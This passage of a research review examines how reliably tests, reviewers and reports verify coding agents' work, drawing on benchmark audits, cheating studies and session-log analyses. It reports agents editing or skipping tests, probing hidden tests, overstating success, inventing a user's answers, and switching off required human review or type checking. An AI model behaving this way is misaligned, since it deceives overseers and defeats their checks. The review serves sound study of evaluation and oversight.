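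A small gap doesn't guarantee quality either, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero. Someone deciding whether to accept a program should therefore look at the held-out score, which was 43% for the genuine compiler and zero for the table.

The paper also tests a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers had checked their work against a well-known public collection of more than 900 test programs, and the compiler passes all of them. On SpecBench, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It handled nearly all valid programs correctly but accepted invalid ones, such as a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. A real compiler must reject such programs, but the public collection has no tests for this.

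The compiler passed 83.3% of the 299 held-out tests and failed about 50. Almost all of the failures came from the 61 tests with invalid programs, so the compiler probably accepted most of those programs. Half of the held-out tests came from the same public collection that the compiler's developers had used, which inflates the pass rate. Zhao and colleagues count this case too as reward hacking, but it looks more like what Krentsel and colleagues call an evaluation gap, in which nobody tested a requirement that everyone would have agreed to.

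SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests can badly overstate how well a program works, but much weaker evidence about how often agents game them.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

A cleaner way to measure gaming is to set tasks that an honest agent must fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in two existing coding benchmarks to contradict the written descriptions, and told agents that the descriptions took priority. An agent that passes has broken its instructions, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

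Zhong and colleagues made two versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that expects a different answer for the same input, so no ordinary program can pass both. The conflicting version seems to measure gaming better, because an agent given the one-off version might take the changed answer for a correction to the description and adapt its program in good faith.

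GPT-5 passed about three quarters of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and just over half of the conflicting ones, despite strict instructions to stop and report a faulty test. Repairs in SWE-bench can involve many files. On short, single-file exercises with the same kind of instructions, GPT-5 cheated only a few per cent of the time. Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that served only to satisfy the tests.

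These rates depended heavily on the set-up:

- With looser instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting short exercises rose from about 1% to more than 85%. On the larger tasks the wording mattered much less.
- An option to stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting larger tasks from just over half to less than a tenth. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.
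- Letting agents read the tests but not change them preserved their ordinary performance. It stopped the edits and left the other tricks available.
- Several attempts with feedback raised the average rate of honest passes slightly and the average rate of cheating slightly more.

The last result agrees with the earlier calculation about retries. An agent that sees the tests does better honest work but has more opportunity to cheat, which supports AI Engineer's advice to keep held-out tests for the final judgement.

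All the models in the experiment date from 2025, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. The rates were also measured when the models had no honest way to succeed, which is presumably uncommon in ordinary work.

### Cheating on ordinary evaluations

Records of ordinary evaluations show much lower rates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government standards agency NIST, searched its own past evaluations for cheating, and *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman) summarises the results. Language models scored the records against a list of known cheating risks, and people then checked every success that CAISI reported.

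Confirmed cases of an agent succeeding by cheating made up well under 1% of the records on coding tasks and most of the security tasks, but roughly 5% on one set of security tasks. CAISI found two broad kinds of cheating. In some runs the agent found the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, and in others it satisfied the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Hamin and Edelman call the rates lower bounds because the search may have missed cases.

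CAISI reports that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, some agents edited the tests, but the grader restored the originals before scoring. The low success rate therefore depends on the defences as well as the agents' behaviour, and a company without them cannot assume it would see the same rate.

Even a modest amount of cheating can make a measurement unreliable if it occurs on the most informative tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software, and its estimated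 time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as failures could underestimate the model, because it might have been able to do those tasks honestly. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model from Anthropic.

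In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests. A test is held out only while the agent cannot reach it, and a capable agent may find a way to reach it that the evaluation's designers did not think of.

METR did not build the model, but its evaluation doesn't quite meet the definition of independent verification, because its agreement with OpenAI required the company to review and approve the published account. METR says the review concerned confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. It also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information.

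### Motive and misunderstanding

The agent's motive makes no difference to how useful a measurement is. CAISI's *Background* to its review defines cheating by what the evaluator meant to measure, whether or not the model understood that. The same holds at a promotion gate. Motive does matter when choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions may not change the behavior of an agent that knows what people want but is trying to get a passing result.

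ImpossibleBench's loosest instructions asked the agent to both follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so an agent that satisfied the tests had obeyed half of the request. But GPT-5 still cheated on more than 85% of the short exercises when the words about passing all the tests were removed. Its rate fell to about 1% only when the instructions said to stop if a test was wrong and not to change the code to fit it. GPT-5 may have assumed that a user's tests show what the user really wants until the instructions said otherwise. OpenAI's older model o3 still cheated on about a third of the exercises under the same explicit instructions, which is harder to explain as a misunderstanding.

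A more direct test keeps the task the same and changes what the agent believes about the checks. In one such experiment, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web dashboard draw its charts faster without changing how they looked, and to mark the work ready for review only if it succeeded. The agent knew that the automatic test of speed and appearance was temporarily unavailable. In rare cases, it reached the target speed by degrading the charts, noted in its reasoning that nothing would catch this, and marked the work ready.

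The researchers restarted one of these runs many times from a point just before the decision, and the model often made the same choice again. When they added a notice that the test was running again, the model stopped submitting the spoiled charts. A similar notice that the test was still out of use had little effect. The second notice included the fact that the test covers speed and appearance, so a reminder of the requirements can't explain the difference. If the model had only misread the request, it should have misread it just as often with the test running.

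This shows that beliefs about checking can drive such behaviour, but not how often they do, because the researchers chose a run in which the agent had already cheated and studied one model closely. In another task, the same model cut corners less often when it expected a senior engineer to inspect the result than when it expected a simple text search.

It is not always clear whether an agent meant to mislead or misunderstood. In one run on a heavily loaded computer, every speed measurement came out above the limit. DeepSeek v4 Pro reasonably decided that the measurements were unreliable. It then estimated the speed from its own rough figures, which happened to add up to just under the limit. Like the agent that compared frame 60 with frame 40 of its game console, it may have believed the result, but it stopped looking once it found an answer it could use. Its written reasoning before a misleading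 report often contained no plan to mislead, so the absence of such a plan is weak evidence of an honest mistake.

### What project maintainers would accept

Reviewers can object to faults that nobody has written a test for. In a study METR (2026) published in March, four maintainers, people who decide what goes into an open-source project, reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents. They work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. That benchmark's tests are held out, meaning the agents never see them, and by METR's counts 265 of the 296 pull requests had passed them.

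METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a change. It also mixed in 47 human changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68% of those, so expert review is evidently noisy too. METR therefore expressed the agents' results as a share of the human rate, so a model with 34% of its work approved would score 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' approval rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's test pass rate. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

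The adjustment assumes that the maintainers reject good work by agents about as often as good work by people, which METR can't check. A second measure gives some reassurance. The maintainers also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, and about 85% of the human changes were at least 80% of the way there. When METR applied that lower bar to the agents, they still scored roughly half of what the tests suggested.

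A rejection does not always contradict the claim that the task is done. The maintainers could reject a change for poor style, for breaking other code, or for not fixing the reported problem. A user who wanted the problem fixed might accept poorly styled code, at least until someone has to modify it. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that basic functional errors made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. In those cases the code passed the tests without doing what the issue asked for.

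The Decoder also reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when the tests decided what counted as success, and about 8 minutes when the maintainers did. METR considers these converted figures less stable than its main result because the benchmark's tasks vary little in length.

The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments as a human contributor normally would. But it also favored them, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which they would otherwise expect in a pull request. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they normally use.

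The study covers five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The newest is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with later models. Approval by maintainers appeared to rise more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 points a year, but that difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. It shrinks to 4.1 points, with a large margin of error, when METR includes only the models that led the field at their release. Joel Becker, one of the researchers, has argued that AI capabilities improve fast enough to close even large gaps quickly. He may be right about this one, but until someone repeats the review, the finding of "half" applies only to agents from 2024 and 2025.

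### Tests that reject correct work

In its main figures, METR assumes that maintainers would reject every change that fails the tests. To check this, METR showed maintainers 31 failed changes covering 27 issues. Only one of the issues had a failed change that a maintainer would accept.

OpenAI came to a very different result on the same benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

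- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details of the solution that the description did not require. One repair needed a new function, and the tests would run only if that function had the name `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that fixed three.
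- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

According to OpenAI's summary, at least 59.4% of the audited problems have tests that reject correct solutions. The body of the article makes a weaker claim, that these problems have faults in their tests, their descriptions or both. The two kinds of fault that clearly cause tests to reject correct work account for 54.3% of the audited problems.

Neither figure applies to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. The audit found 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362 in this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the share of flawed problems at 5% to 10%. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

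The selection of problems explains part of the difference from METR's one issue in 27. Maintainers also apply a stricter standard than the engineers did, so they may reject a working fix for its style after an unfair test has already rejected it. 27 issues are also too few to rule out a rate several times higher.

SWE-bench's tests come from the pull request in which a human developer fixed the problem, so in many cases the person who wrote the fix probably wrote the tests too. Such tests check for one particular solution, down to the names its author chose. Human developers thus make a mistake similar to that of an agent that writes tests after seeing its own code.

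An unfair test can also make a pass suspicious. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the description does not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included information about the option from the software's published release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it probed could reproduce some of the benchmark's solutions or descriptions from memory. The tests were hidden during the evaluation, but the answers had been on the public internet for years.

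OpenAI therefore recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 public ones. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

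The audit also covered the opposite fault, tests that check too little and let incomplete work pass. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. The agents were thus less likely than people to notice that a test was too easy, which is similar to how agents write lax tests for their own repairs.

The best models now pass 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so these models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the total. Weak tests can explain many of those passes. Others may come from models that guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

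OpenAI has an interest in reporting unfair tests, because they lower its models' scores. But it also reports weak tests, which raise those scores, and its examples from SWE-bench Verified are easy to check.

Tests that are too strict do less direct harm to someone who relies on a pass than tests that are too lenient. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 results are correct and the tests miss a fifth of the wrong ones. If strict tests accept only 60% of the correct results instead of 95%, then 36 correct and 8 wrong results pass. The share of passes that are correct falls only modestly, from 88% to 82%, but 24 correct results fail.

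The risk is larger when an agent has to keep working until such a test passes. The agent is then in much the same position as those in ImpossibleBench. It can report that the test is wrong or change a correct program until the test passes.

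## What records of real coding sessions and production failures show

In ordinary work there is usually no official grader, so the developer has to judge the work from the agent's report, the code and what happens when someone tries to use it. Three research groups have studied logs of such work, all drawing at least partly on the same collection, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). It contains about 6,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their conversations with coding agents, including the commands the agents ran.

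### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined 5,785 SWE-chat sessions with 14,789 that developers had published through SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories. GPT-5.4 searched all 20,574 sessions for "misalignment" episodes, in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. It found 29,896, then discarded those that the conversation did not support in a second pass, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

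In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent misreported the state of its own work, usually by claiming success too early. For example, an agent says that a deployment succeeded, and the developer's next message shows that it failed. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading the request (26.95%) were more common. One episode can count in several categories.

The 22.58% is a share of objections, not the chance that a report is false. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained one. The count leaves out false reports that developers missed or fixed without comment.

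The logs also contain little evidence of why agents misreport. In nearly half of these episodes, GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause from the conversation. An agent can produce the same message whether it ignored a failed test or never ran a test.

Tang and colleagues report that misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. The number of episodes per user message fell over the same period, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise in share was not statistically significant when code-editor agents and command-line agents were analyzed separately. Misreporting is more common among episodes from command-line agents, and those agents supplied more of the later sessions, so the mix of tools may explain part of the trend.

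In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only time or trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. These severity labels are rough, since GPT-5.4 matched the human consensus on only 64% of a sample. Tang and colleagues warn that the low severity may depend on developers watching closely. Among the few episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% needed the developer to push back before the agent fixed the problem. That figure partly reflects the method, though, because an agent that corrects itself before anyone complains rarely produces an episode.

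### Claims that agents later took back

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) started with 1,221 of Tang and colleagues' misreporting episodes. They kept the cases where a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted that the claim was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 of these claims by comparing each one with the session's record.

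They call a claim "unfaithful" if it contradicts the record or goes further than the record supports. This is broader than an overclaim because it also covers claims by agents that did everything they described but drew too strong a conclusion from it.

| Kind of unfaithful claim | Number | Share of 339 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", when two of the page's controls are unchanged |
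| Misreported observation | 45 | 13.3% | 14 pending to-do items reported, when there are 10 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 | 12.4% | A possible cause of silent audio presented as the established one |
| Evidence from the wrong place | 28 | 8.3% | A fix "already on that PR", when the pull request was merged before the fix existed |

Some claims fall into two categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

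In one case, an agent had to update a contributor's pull request. It merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to a new branch in the main project instead of the contributor's own copy, so the pull request was not updated. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts.

Another agent was repairing a plugin that hung when its host program started. It rebuilt the plugin and started it with a mock client, a simple stand-in for the host. Initialization took 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should now start normally. When the user tried it, it hung again. In Krentsel and colleagues' terms, this is a model gap, because the test conditions did not match those of real use.

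Exposing the two problems required checking the pull request's destination and starting the plugin in the real program. Checking whether the agents had run their tests would not have exposed either one.

The 69.3% figure describes only mistakes that came to light, because each case required a user who noticed the mistake and an agent that conceded it. A wrong explanation of a bug is harder to notice than software that still hangs, and can go unnoticed for a long time if the repair happens to work. Faulty explanations may therefore be more common than the table suggests.

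### What a challenged claim costs

After a challenge, users needed an average of 4.3 further turns to deal with the problem, and logged agent activity averaged 12.7 minutes. A few long cases raise these averages. The medians were 3 turns and 5.6 minutes, and the slowest tenth took more than 32 minutes.

The 12.7 minutes cover only the time when the agent was responding or running tools. They leave out the time the user spent reading, testing or working out what had gone wrong, which may well be longer. They also include repairs that somebody would have had to make even if the agent had admitted the failure at once, so the figure doesn't isolate the time lost to the false claim.

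Yang and colleagues also labelled 40.28% of users' messages in these exchanges as dissatisfied, compared with 17.90% in other SWE-chat sessions. Some of that dissatisfaction was surely about the broken software and not the report.

### Reports that nobody had complained about

To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues also drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, regardless of complaints. They took one report from each session where they could, which gave 435 usable reports. One researcher compared every report with the record of the work that preceded it, and another verified the labels.

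Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. Of these, 62 had exactly one and 57 had three or more. A claim counted as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or could not support it; a missing test alone did not count against an agent. A small error in an otherwise accurate report still counted, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks failed. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for the whole collection, partly because they could not settle every claim.

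They then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to list the checkable claims in a report and compare each with the record. Its instructions are based on the categories in the table above. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

FaithDetector reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, against 80.42% for the simple question. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims, and each F1 score combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real cases found). For every 100 unfaithful claims, FaithDetector finds 87 and raises about 9 false alarms, compared with 60 found and about 16 false alarms with the simple question.

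FaithDetector did far better than the judges in Advani's study, which barely beat guessing. But its job is easier, because it only has to compare statements with a record, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a task had succeeded. It also runs on a much newer model.

The 93% score may not predict the accuracy a company would get. Yang and colleagues both built the detector and wrote the labels, and they acknowledge that the two may share errors. The score covers only claims that the annotators had identified and could settle. All the sessions come from public repositories. Nobody has tested whether the alarms help reviewers make better decisions. Yang and colleagues also warn that an agent trained to satisfy the detector might learn to evade it.

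Even with more accurate labels, FaithDetector could find a contradiction only if the record contained one, so it would not flag the invoice agent's report.

### How many cases are severe

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for "overselling", in which an agent leads a reasonable user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. Claude Opus 5 judged each session against a written rubric. When it marked a case as severe, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the best argument for the agent and could overturn the verdict.

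Transluce gives a headline rate of about 2% of 8,600 sessions, but that rate comes from the SWE-chat sessions. The other sessions were Transluce's own and look very different.

| Sessions | Number judged | Severe overselling | Any overselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% | 34.7% |
| Transluce's own | 3,627 | 0.1% | 5.7% |

Across both groups, severe overselling occurred in about 1.1% of sessions. The gap between the groups could come from the tasks, the models or how people supervised the models. Because the rates differed between these groups, neither can be assumed to hold for another team.

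A case is severe if the conduct is flagrant or the consequences are serious, such as an untested change going live. In one example, an agent had to interview a user about a planned product and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question, saved the answers as the user's decisions and presented a summary. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

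A milder case involved a new link on a web page. The agent had deployed the code and tested several functions properly, but it could not get past the login screen to see the page. It still listed the link under "Verified working". The link may well have been there, and the user could check quickly.

Transluce also measured "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. It found this in 14.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, with severe cases in 1.9%. One project required human review before any change could enter its main version. An agent switched the requirement off, merged its change and switched the requirement back on. The change then went live automatically. Another agent disabled type checking, an automatic search for certain coding errors, by adding a line to the files in two directories.

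A single developer's sessions account for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that project had unusually detailed review rules for agents to break. The rate is therefore unreliable, but the cases are still relevant to any promotion gate, because held-out tests and required reviews give little protection if the agent has permission to turn them off.

### Why the rates do not contradict one another

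The three studies measured different things, so their rates of agents misreporting their work (about 2%, 23% and 37%) do not necessarily conflict.

| Study | Share of what | How the researchers found cases | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce: 1.8% | SWE-chat sessions | A model read whole sessions | Severe overselling only |
| Tang and colleagues: 22.58% | Episodes in which a developer objected | A model searched for objections | Any misreport the developer challenged |
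| Yang and colleagues: 37.24% | Sampled work reports | People compared reports with the record | At least one unfaithful claim, however small |

All three figures can be true of the same work. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 sessions, each ending in one report, 370 reports (37%) contain an unfaithful claim, and the claim is severe in 20 of them (2% of all reports). Developers object 800 times, mostly to ignored instructions and misread requests, and 180 of those objections (22.5%) concern a false report.

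When Transluce includes the milder cases, its SWE-chat rate is 34.7%, close to Yang and colleagues' 37.24%. The similarity is reassuring because one figure came from a model with a rubric and the other from people with the records. But both groups sampled SWE-chat, so this is not a replication on new data. Tang and colleagues also used SWE-chat, and supplied the cases for Yang and colleagues' categories.

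That collection also covers a narrow range of agents. Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for 3,741 of the 4,788 sessions that Transluce judged for overselling, and the SWE-chat sessions in Tang and colleagues' study date from January to April 2026. Anthropic has released several stronger models since then. The developers were early adopters working in public, and rates may be higher or lower for private company code.

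The 37% is the most useful of these figures for someone about to rely on an agent's report, because it covers reports that nobody had yet questioned. The severe rate is more relevant to a company estimating how often a false report will do real harm.

### Complaints on Reddit

Session logs mostly come from programmers who chose to publish them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) instead uses complaints from Reddit. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight communities about AI tools. A language model found 4,367 posts that described an agent handling a delegated task in a way the user had not expected, with 6,623 separate failures among them.

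In 10.3% of the failures, the agent misreported its own actions. In one account, an agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one was unchanged. The largest category, at 15.4%, was failures in which the agent kept running without making progress. Only 1.9% involved an agent satisfying a check but missing its purpose. For example, one user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked them to be skipped.

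Complaints like these show that a failure happens and what it looks like to the person affected. They can't show how often it happens, because people post about what annoyed or surprised them and nobody knows how many tasks went well without a post. They also leave out false reports that users still believe, because those users have no reason to complain.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users to test part of this problem. Each read short scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether the same thing had happened to them. The failures' ranking on Reddit had essentially no correlation with their ranking in the survey (0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Excessive flattery or apology, for instance, made up 1.3% of the Reddit failures, but 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced it.

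People also had trouble recalling these failures without prompting. Before they saw any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 could describe a specific failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds. After they saw the scenarios, at least one person reported having experienced each kind.

The participants also tended to consider the most severe failures the hardest to notice. If they are right, complaints will underrepresent those failures. The survey will too, to some extent, since people can report only what they eventually noticed. Only 14 to 17 participants rated each kind of failure.

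### Amazon's outages

Few public records follow an agent's mistake into production. The best-known case is a 13-hour disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported it, citing four unnamed sources, and Landymore summarises that account in *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a running system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the disruption followed. The agent had the same permissions as a human operator, and no second person had to approve the change, although Amazon usually required this. The sources also described an earlier outage that involved another Amazon AI tool and again lacked a second approval.

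Amazon disputes much of this. It attributes the disruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect. It says the disruption affected only one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But it had earlier told the Financial Times, in a statement Landymore quotes, that "in both instances, this was user error". The two statements seem to conflict unless the other event happened outside AWS.

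The two accounts of the December disruption are more compatible than they sound, because someone can give an agent too much access by mistake and the agent can then make a bad decision with it. Amazon is right that the access was a human responsibility. Its comparison with other tools is less convincing, because an ordinary script deletes an environment only if a person wrote that instruction. Amazon later introduced mandatory peer review for production access, which is consistent with the claim that no second person had to approve the change, though Amazon's reply does not address that claim directly.

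The evidence is weaker for a second set of incidents. Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early 2026, according to the Financial Times. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) connects the trouble with "inaccurate advice" that an AI agent took from an old internal wiki. If that is right, a test based on the same wiki page would have contained the same mistake. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents it reviewed was related to AI, and that none involved code written by AI. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". According to CNBC, that reference was removed before Amazon's meeting about the outages.

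The public accounts of the two Amazon cases concern permissions, approvals and bad advice. They do not establish what tests anyone ran, so neither case is a documented example of an agent's own tests passing before a production failure.

Yang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to make sure certain database tables always had the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported that all tasks were complete. But for tables whose keys were already in the new format, the program stopped before restoring missing indexes, and the tests did not cover that case. In another session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it had examined the previous version, and the new one had not yet started.

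These records cover coding sessions, not outages, and Yang and colleagues do not say who wrote the tests. To trace a production failure to an agent's own tests, we would need an incident report that states who wrote the tests, what they covered and that the faulty version had passed them.

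## How organisations say they check agents before production

Incident reports contain little information about testing, so the best evidence of ordinary practice comes from organisations' survey answers and their written release procedures.

### Teams that build agents

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned people who build agents for companies and their customers. They interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey of 47 questions between July and October 2025. They recruited through a Berkeley summit, an online course, a meetup and professional networks, so the 306 respondents are not a random sample. The main results cover the 86 respondents whose systems were in production or a pilot.

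Every question was optional, and only 31 of the 86 answered the one about evaluation methods. They could choose more than one.

| Evaluation method | Share | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% | 23 |
| An LLM judge | 52% | 16 |
| Fixed rules | 42% | 13 |
| Both people and an LLM judge | 39% | 12 |

The paper's abstract says, based on the first row, that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". The survey question can't show that human evaluation is the primary method, because it allowed several answers and a team that checks a few outputs by hand also counts. Even if the sample of 31 were random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57% to 86%. The category also includes experts, operators and end users who validate outputs, though a customer who spots a wrong answer is not checking the agent before production.

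Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no fixed set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users receive different versions. The other five had built their own task sets. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge also used human reviewers. In two cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without the random sample, nobody would find out when the judge was confident but wrong.

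These teams also kept their agents on short tasks. Of the 60 survey respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Pan and colleagues collected the data in 2025, and coding agents in particular now work for much longer.

*Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), which examines how people evaluate products built on language models, describes a similar reliance on developers' intuition, user feedback and experts, with teams working out for themselves what to measure. An agent's developer therefore commonly sets the criteria for judging it, which is the second meaning of "the same party".

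Human review is not necessarily accurate, either. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares three ways of deciding whether a business agent in production had completed its task. These are the results for one agent:

| Who decided | "Complete" verdicts that were right | Completed tasks recognised | All verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
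| LLM judge alone | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| People alone | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% |
| People and judge together | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a sample of 78 cases, 26 of them completed. In that sample, people working alone would have approved 37 cases, of which 19 were complete. This means 51% of the cases they approved were complete, compared with 33% of all cases. Human review can therefore be a weak check, although the ranking may not hold elsewhere because the paper gives no confidence intervals and its reference labels also came from people.

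### What developers say they trust

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed 1,100 developers and other professionals in late April 2026. In that survey, 59% said they were using AI agents in their work, for development or otherwise, up from 31% in its 2025 survey. According to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60% block agents from making unapproved changes to a system. Blocking unapproved changes limits the damage an agent can do, but the person approving a change still has to find out whether it works.

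Stack Overflow ran its annual survey between 23 June and 5 August. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports 30,903 valid responses from 169 countries, all from volunteers who came through Stack Overflow's site, blog and mailing list. Almost half said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. The first answer is hard to interpret here because a developer who reruns the agent's own tests and sees them pass may well feel that she has verified the work.

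Stack Overflow changed the wording of its annual survey this year. It used to ask about AI tools "in your development process" and now asks about AI tools or agents "in your role at work", according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). Changes in reported adoption since 2025 may partly reflect the new question.

Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025). 90% used AI at work, and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated (Google Cloud, 2025). Google sells AI coding tools, so this is partly a vendor's survey, though the figure on distrust does not favour its products.

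JetBrains, which sells programming software and AI assistants, also ran a survey in 2026, with 28,945 valid responses according to IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026). It found that 58% of developers had to spend more time reviewing AI output. @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」* (2026) reports how many developers were willing to leave particular jobs to AI:

| Job | Mid-2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
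| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Writing application logic | 18% | 50% |
| Code review, entirely | 33% | 43% |

If the same people answered all the questions, at least a quarter of them would leave both the application logic and its tests to AI, because the two shares, 75% and 50%, add up to 125%. They might use separate agents for the two jobs, or read the tests carefully afterwards.

None of these surveys reports who wrote the tests that an agent's work had to pass. JetBrains comes closest, but it measured willingness rather than practice. A survey could fill much of this gap by asking developers who wrote the tests for the last change they accepted from an agent, and whether anyone else read those tests before the merge.

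Sonar surveyed over 1,100 developers and reported a "verification bottleneck" in *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The records that He and colleagues present from a single company, described below, are better evidence for it.

### Rules built into coding tools

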